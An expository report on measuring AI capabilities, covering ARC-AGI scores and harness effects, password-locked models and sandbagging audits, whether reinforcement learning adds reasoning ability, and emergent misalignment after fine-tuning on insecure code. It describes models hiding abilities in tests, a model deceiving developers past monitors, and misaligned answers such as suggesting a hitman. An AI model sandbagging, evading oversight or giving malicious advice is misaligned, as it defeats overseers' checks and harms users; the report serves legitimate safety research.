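OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and his colleagues that introduced the test. By December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses unpublished puzzles, gives the model no tools by default and reports a single run.

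ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise older parts of the session when the session grows too long.

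| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 0.5% was the highest score at launch. A model could earn that by finishing the first level of one five-level game out of 13 at human speed and scoring nothing in the others. The next releases, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The jump came in July, when Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

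The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2%. Either score puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that harness. The 97.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's results table, which does not label the harness but appears to list each model's best result.

### Learning during a test and training between versions

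When GPT-6 Astra plays s5i5, it learns the game through its context and notes while its weights stay fixed, so the model retains nothing it learned about the game after the run ends. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, OpenAI trained new weights, and anything the model gained from that training is available before the first move. A single score reflects both the training and the learning during the run. It shows how well a model with these weights learned these games, but not how the weights came to be good at it.

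*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns during the test games without training any weights on them. It plays with no internet connection, tries short batches of moves, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files that it can reread. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. However, one of the submissions Frieder selected switched after six hours to weights that had gone through extra reinforcement learning beforehand, so both preparation and learning during the games played a part.

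Other systems change their weights during the test. In test-time training, the program briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before it answers. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024, and the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) presents such results as evidence that learning from individual puzzles can beat pretraining. A frozen commercial model can't adapt this way, so even if it gets the same score as a system that uses test-time training, the two scores measure different kinds of adaptation.

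It is harder to tell what training between versions has added. Newer models may be better at learning in general, or they may have practised on very similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how the second could happen even if nobody leaked the private puzzles. A developer could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The private puzzles would still be new, but most would be close to something in training. ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Gemini 3 used the test's colour code, calling 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC-AGI.

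That shows familiarity with the format, but it does not prove that practice explains the scores. Two other results also suggest that it does. Faisal reports that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, about twelve times o3's score. So small a model is unlikely to be more intelligent than o3 in any general sense. And skill at the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 has often failed to carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

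### The gap between harnesses

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% came from the same weights, so training cannot explain the difference. OpenAI had looked into the effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When its reasoning was kept and older material was summarised, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

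Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning turned off. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

In this report's terms, the adapted harness elicits a capability that the weights already support. But it does so by letting the model accumulate experience, which a cleverly worded instruction could not replace. Even a bright person would be slow to learn a game if she forgot her reasoning after every move.

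Which score is fair depends on its purpose. ARC Prize defended its standardised approach, The Decoder reported, because it wants to compare developers on equal terms. OpenAI points out that its customers get the adapted settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. For a safety assessment, OpenAI has the better argument, since people will use the model with its memory switched on. An assessor who relied on the standard score in July would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely learn an unfamiliar system.

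The model could do much more than even OpenAI's settings showed. That same month, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported scores on the public games of 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% with two Claude models. The harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or setting and counted the better result.

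The people who designed the procedure deserve some of the credit for that success. ARC Prize had earlier found that such help can work unevenly. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Still, a determined misuser can design a harness too, and an assessor who wants to know the most a model can do has to try several.

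### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

In chess, researchers can vary the novelty of a problem by degrees while the rules stay the same. Thousands of recorded games pass through the same opening positions, so a model may remember a good reply. Other legal positions resemble nothing in any collection of games, so the model has to work out a move. In *Trapped in the past?*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) sorted positions by how close they were likely to be to a model's training data and tested several generations of OpenAI's GPT models on them, with different amounts of reasoning. A chess engine can judge the quality of any move, so the researchers could measure performance the same way across all the positions.

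Performance fell steadily as positions became less familiar, and on the most unfamiliar ones it was no better than random play. Newer models were stronger overall, but they had improved much less on positions unlike their training data. Models played better when they reasoned before a move.

A decline by itself would prove little, because human experts rely on familiar patterns too. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that chess masters lose most of their remarkable memory for positions when the pieces are placed at random. The fall to chance is stronger evidence, because even a beginner who has just learned the rules will take an undefended queen in an unfamiliar position, which is better than random play. But the study came out in January 2026, two months before frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and eight months before GPT-6 Astra. Newer models have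 since overtaken the ones it tested, so rerunning it with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old results.

### Are models mostly crystallized intelligence?

By the middle of 2026, some people concerned with AI safety had concluded that language models have mostly crystallized intelligence. They think training builds up knowledge and practised skill very well, which is enough for excellent exam results, but that a model with a top exam score copes much worse with an unfamiliar problem than a person with the same score would. They see this as a matter of degree, and accept that models reason and that there is a continuum between a shallow rule of thumb and a deep understanding that works anywhere. They expect the fastest progress where companies can produce training data cheaply and check answers automatically, as in programming and mathematics, and slower progress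 elsewhere.

If that is right, it is good news for safety, at least for a while, because weak fluid intelligence makes a successful deception less likely. A model that tried to deceive its developers would have to get past ability tests, other models that monitor it and researchers who examine its internal workings. It would have had little practice at this, and one slip could expose it, so imperfect oversight may be enough.

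The same people warn that this advantage could disappear. Companies have strong reasons to look for methods that learn from less data, and a breakthrough could bring a sudden jump in ability that today's safety techniques were not designed for. Memory could also erode the advantage gradually. A model that saves its solution to a new problem only has to solve it once, so learning after release can partly make up for weak fluid intelligence.

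One test that supporters of this view proposed was performance on new games, especially games where habits from other games don't help. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that, and its results supported their view in the spring but no longer do. On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet had expected models to take about a year to master the test, depending on how hard developers targeted it, but they took six months.

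The argument may still hold in a weaker form. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, so some of what looks like fluid intelligence may be practice at puzzle games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this explanation less plausible than it was for the grids but doesn't rule it out. ARC Prize itself points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the model impressive and says the key unknown is how robust its ability is. He expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks and do best where answers can be checked.

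The weaker form is much less reassuring about safety. A monitoring system also has rules that a model could discover by trying things and watching what happens. It is unknown whether skill at s5i5 carries over to monitoring systems, but developers can no longer assume that a model will fail in an unfamiliar environment.

### Tasks that call for new ideas

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has rules that somebody wrote and that enough probing will reveal, but researchers have no such guarantee about the problems they study. ARC Prize is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

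One possible test would be to have a model invent a way of training AI systems that works as well as one human researchers had recently devised. The tester would have to make sure that the model had never been exposed to the human method, since otherwise it could succeed through recall. Scoring would also be difficult, because evaluating a new training method requires slow and expensive experiments.

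A mathematical proof is easier to judge, since a computer can check it once it is written in a formal language. Current models already contribute to major mathematical discoveries. Faisal notes that ARC Prize's December announcement pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. That success fits the expectation, shared by Marcus and those who see models as mostly crystallized intelligence, that models will do best where answers can be checked.

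## Further training: does it add ability or bring out what was there?

When further training raises a model's score, it may have added an ability or only brought out one the model already had. Some researchers study this by hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much training it takes to recover it. Others take a model that reinforcement learning has made better at reasoning, and check whether the earlier version could already find the right answers if given enough attempts.

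### Password-locked models

A model may have an ability that none of a tester's prompts bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when fine-tuning can reveal such abilities. They say a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, as a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would in a translation task.

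Few natural examples of hidden abilities are known, so the researchers made their own. Using examples of both behaviors, they trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers can use the password to measure what this "password-locked" model is able to do, then see how much of that ability a tester can recover without the password.

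They locked DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, the weak model had 1 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

On tasks that call for a long answer, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a whole program gives the model much more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

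The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that, because of this weakness, such a test supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

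Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each branch had its own password. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, training on either one helped unlock the other.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester has no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer. This often worked for programming and code critiques. It did badly in mathematics because the weak model was so poor that the model trained to imitate it almost never produced a correct solution, so there were few correct answers to reward.

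### Fine-tuning as a test

A tester who relies on prompting has to guess which prompt will work. Fine-tuning on a few good answers can remove the need to guess, which makes it attractive for testing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already planning to use fine-tuning when Greenblatt and colleagues wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that lists fine-tuning on the capability in question among its methods and commits the company to an effort in line with the resources of likely misusers. The paper rates this fairly well but criticizes the policy for not specifying how much computing power the fine-tuning uses.

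The amount of training matters because it indicates how many resources misuse would require. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a missing one takes more resources, and the amount is easier to predict. If one demonstration is enough to make a model good at a dangerous task, an assessor should treat the model as already capable of it.

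Taylor, Black and colleagues tested how far such a probe can be trusted in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means concealing one's ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two with locks and three without, and another team had to work out which had locks. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in the locked models, whereas training on unrelated tasks did not. But the demonstration also improved some of the models without locks. Even with fine-tuning, the second team judged only two of the five models correctly.

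The false alarms make sense because a demonstration can also help an honest model, for instance by showing it the expected form of an answer. They matter a great deal if the assessor wants to know whether the model was concealing something, but less if the assessor only wants to know how capable it could become, since the higher score is then the right one to use regardless of what caused the gap. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning to remove sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging.

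Password locks may also be unusually easy to open. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking small models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that acquired it later. An ability that a model never learned to use on request might be even harder to find. The probe also assumes that the model does not resist the training.

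A failed attempt to bring out an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the demonstrations may have been poor or the training too short. But if training goes on long enough, it starts to teach the model new abilities instead of revealing ones it already had.

### Counting attempts

Nobody hid anything in the models at the centre of the second dispute, which is about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, gives each solution a weight that depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

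A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. If the model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a group of eight contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.08%.

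So this kind of training needs occasional successes to build on, which is why some researchers suspect that it only amplifies them. They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose that a base model solves every problem on a benchmark 2% of the time. After training, it always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest.

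| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves thirty times as many problems as the base model. With 46 or more, the base model solves more, because it can solve every problem given enough attempts, while the trained model can no longer solve two-fifths of them. When the two models' curves cross like this, training has made the model reliable on some problems it could already solve and less able to solve others. If the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts, that would suggest it had learned to solve new problems.

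For misuse, the 60% can matter more than the 99.4%. Someone who can easily check answers, for instance by running a program, could use the base model and try 256 times. Without a way to check, they would get about five right answers out of 256 and couldn't tell which ones they were. Repeated attempts also help little when each failure is expensive or attracts attention. In the last two cases, training makes a useless model useful, even though it has taught the model nothing new.

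### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

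A model with 128 attempts might sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

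The trained models wrote less varied answers, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why extra attempts helped them less. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's, the base model still did better. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, and concluded that the training had taught it no new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method called distillation, did better than the base model at every number of attempts.

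Pass@k is an average, however, so a model that starts solving ten problems and stops solving ten others has the same score as one that has not changed. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) makes the related point that even an improved score does not show that training preserved everything the starting model could do. To check that, a developer needs to compare the starting and trained models problem by problem.

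### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They reported that a model trained for long enough can solve some problems that its base model fails on even after many attempts. Longer training could help in principle because, as the model becomes reliable at one kind of step, it begins to solve harder problems that depend on that step occasionally, and training can then reward those successes too.

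In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is reaching an answer before the length limit, which affects the score because an unfinished solution gets zero. Reliability is being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the loss from problems that the starting model solved but the trained model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

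When length limits were tight, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models could recover most of that by writing more. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics problems, these sixteen gained an average of 3.2 percentage points from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets.

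Yang also checked 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at one length limit. Given 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when both models tried again, and the result for nine depended on the form of the answer, which left three.

At the length limit used in its training, the later version of ProRL's gain on physics came entirely from finishing more answers. Across the models, longer training was only weakly correlated with greater reach (0.13). The result depends on a strict definition of reach. If reach also included problems on which the starting model was never right but sometimes ran out of space, the later version of ProRL would have gained 6.7 points. All 20 models started from versions already distilled from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

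Results for agents give more support to the idea that training adds ability. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching through documents. After three rounds of training, the better of its two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 by the original model. In a separate test, the original failed some questions in all 16 attempts. The trained agent, which had not trained on those questions, solved 37.2% of them at least some of the time. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over many turns might give a model new experience that single answers do not.

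Sixteen attempts is still not many. A model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so the original model could probably have solved some of the "unsolved" questions with more tries. The curves in Yue's study often crossed at well over 16 attempts, and the same could happen here.

The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at various points in their pretraining. The paper found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 when it followed supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and raised both when applied directly to the pretrained model. Training order cannot fully explain the dispute, because the mathematics models in Yue's study had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their base models still overtook them.

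### Reliable steps and whole tasks

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how practice on single steps could get a model past the kind of barrier that Li and Liu describe. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time completes the whole task in 0.24% of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the model completes the task in 17% of attempts. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but for the user, the model can now do a task it almost always failed before.

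Wang and colleagues tested this with invented systems of arithmetic. In one, each quantity is a row of three letters, and adding two quantities moves each letter along the alphabet, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C makes B, D, B. They trained models on single additions and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight after training. The average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

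Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because, they argue, a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts is not exhaustive. In their example, a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has only about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Many of the problems that looked impossible may have been solvable, but only rarely. If so, a tester who sampled more would have called the same change elicitation.

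The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single steps they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept those skills. After further training, an earlier finding that a model can do something may therefore be as out of date as a finding that it can't.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers better evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial system of rules for shortening strings of letters, so they knew everything in its training data. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model could then reduce "bae" to "bc" and "bc" to "a". Harder problems took too many of these small steps to fit within the limit on the model's output length.

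The researchers then rewarded the model only for ending on the right letter. At first, it got better at the small steps. Later, it began to use shortcuts that its pretraining data had not included, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", and applied them repeatedly in new problems. Before this training, the model had failed on all 32 of the hardest problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

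Training only on the model's own successful solutions worked less well than reinforcement learning, because some of them contained invalid shortcuts that happened to lead to the right letter, and the model copied these too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it is less likely to reinforce a shortcut that usually gives the wrong answer. Valid shortcuts developed readily only when the pretraining data contained several reductions in a row, and the same number of reductions scattered through the data did not have this effect.

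The result also held when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, simplified logical circuits. On problems too long for the one-step-at-a-time method, the trained model solved 57 of 160 with 16 attempts each, while the version before reinforcement learning rarely solved any with 1,024 attempts each. Training had neither shown nor required one type of simplification, but the trained model used it correctly in seven of the nine circuits where it applied.

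With a longer limit, the earlier version could presumably have solved many of these problems by small steps, since it solved 39 of the 40 that fitted within the limit. In Yang's terms, much of the gain might count as finishing. But a child who replaces repeated addition with multiplication has learned something, even if she could in principle already work out every sum. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can create a more efficient method of this kind, but not that it can teach the model a step it had no way of doing before.

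### Which problems training can bring within reach

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. Qu proposes measuring how often the model completes the whole task over many attempts, and how well it does each step separately when the tester supplies the correct earlier steps. Together, these measurements suggest what further training is likely to do.

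| Before training, the model can … | Likely effect of reinforcement learning | What the scores would show |
|---|---|---|
| do the steps and sometimes the whole task | makes success more reliable | pass@1 rises, pass@k at large k changes little |
| do the steps but almost never the whole task | may teach the model to combine them | both rise if it works |
| not do some of the steps | little, until the model learns them | both stay low |

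Most of the models in Yang's comparison seem to fit the top row, while Abdulsalam and colleagues designed their hard problems to fit the middle one. The boundaries between rows are gradual, and a low score on the separate steps may only mean that the tester divided the task badly. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some did each step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. After a modest amount of training on combined steps, they began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

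Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, chose 20 that it had solved only with difficulty or not at all, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those. They then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set of problems, and ran the whole process for three rounds. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

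It is hard to say whether those few solutions taught the models something or brought out what they already knew, and Cai and colleagues didn't measure this. The solutions came from a stronger model, so they could have contained new methods. But each round used only 20 examples, which by the reasoning of Donoway and colleagues suggests that much of the ability was latent. The answer would hardly matter to someone trying to misuse a model, because the worked examples are easy to get either way.

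Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that are small by commercial standards. Developers of the largest models train them for much longer, which could produce different results. Outsiders usually can't check, because they have no access to the version from before the training.

An assessor with that access can still use these findings as a warning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. If a model completes a dangerous task once in 50 attempts, a report that gives only pass@1 will show a success rate of 2%, but further training may be able to make that success reliable. Similar caution applies to a model that can do every step of a task but never completes the whole task, because a few worked solutions might be enough for it to connect the steps.

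The developer can also do the training itself and test the result, as OpenAI did before releasing the weights of gpt-oss. It would need to test the retrained model's behavior as well as its abilities, since even training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in situations far removed from that task.

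## Emergent misalignment: narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained in one bad behavior, such as writing unsafe code, starts to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. Researchers first described it in February 2025 and have since found it in many models, but they disagree about what causes it and how easily further training can undo it.

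### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests it had not seen.

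The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly, and collected many answers to each. Another copy of GPT-4o gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for harm and one for coherence. The researchers used the coherence score to leave out gibberish.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. For instance, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The *Peer Review File* published with the article also includes rates that James Chua and colleagues measured after training models on harmful advice instead of code.

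| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | nothing further | 0% |
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code | about 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | harmful medical, legal or security advice | 40% to 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | harmful medical, legal or security advice | 5% to 18% |

Less capable models showed less of the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had lower rates than GPT-4o, and the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, stayed below 10%. But when the questions asked for answers as Python code, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

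Eight questions is a small test, and the researchers had selected them. They also used 48 questions fixed in advance, and a referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a misaligned-answer rate of about 3% or less on these. Betley and colleagues replied with new results for GPT-4.1, which had a much higher rate. The fine-tuned models also repeated common falsehoods more often on the TruthfulQA benchmark.

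### What the controls rule out

To check whether any further training would weaken a model's good behaviour, Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code written for the same requests. These models gave almost no misaligned answers, which shows that the security flaws in the insecure code contributed to the misalignment.

Another possible explanation was that the training had only removed the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. The researchers compared it with "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to comply with such requests. The jailbroken models complied, but did not become malicious towards users who asked harmless questions. The insecure-code models did become malicious towards these users, yet typically still refused explicitly harmful requests.

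In the most informative control, the code was still insecure, but users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on these examples answered the eight questions normally, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the code implies, which is malicious when a programmer hides a flaw in a stranger's software but not when a teacher has asked for the flaw.

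A referee suggested a less anthropomorphic explanation, in which the classroom wording is a strong cue that the model associates with what it learns. Later work partly supports this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when they added a sentence about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. The same wording had almost no effect on models trained on secure code, or on GPT-4o. So a legitimate reason greatly weakens the effect, but in at least one model, plain questions don't reveal some of the misalignment that remains.

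Safety training is not the cause either, because a base version of the Qwen model without any also became misaligned after training on insecure code. This model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, which makes its rates of misalignment hard to compare with those of the other models.

### A persona learned in pretraining

One leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a type of character the model had already learned in pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text.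 Of the 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

They then altered the activations directly, a method called steering:

h ← h + α·v

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the direction that represents a feature, and α for the strength of the change. The feature with the largest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models the researchers examined from the aligned ones.

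On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so strengthening the villain reduces the training error and also brings out the villain's other habits. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. A reward is a single number with far less information than a written example, so much of the malice probably came from the model itself. The retrained model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

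In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

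Steering is good evidence that these features can cause misaligned behaviour, but no single feature seems to cause all of it. In the OpenAI study, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviour matched the effect of any one feature.

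### Why training finds the broad solution

The persona account doesn't explain why the model doesn't learn to be malicious only when it writes code. Part of the reason is that nothing in the 6,000 examples rewards it for behaving well elsewhere. A general tendency to do harm fits the data just as well as a tendency to do harm only in code, which needs the extra condition that the task is coding.

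Anna Soligo and colleagues compared a narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the kind of task it was trained on, with a general one, in which it misbehaves broadly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that training reaches the general solution much more easily, judged by efficiency and stability. The narrow solution does exist. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo's group looked for it by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Such a penalty can keep the misbehaviour narrow because it discourages changes to the model's other answers.

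Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training might find the narrow solution by chance. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training, which can lead to a different solution. No run behaved meaningfully better elsewhere while learning the advice equally well. This fits Soligo's result, though the test covered only one model and one dataset.

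### How uneven the effect is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that describing the effect as an evil persona makes it sound more general than it is. They took 822 prompts from real users that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the training data. Prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers are presumably harder to predict.

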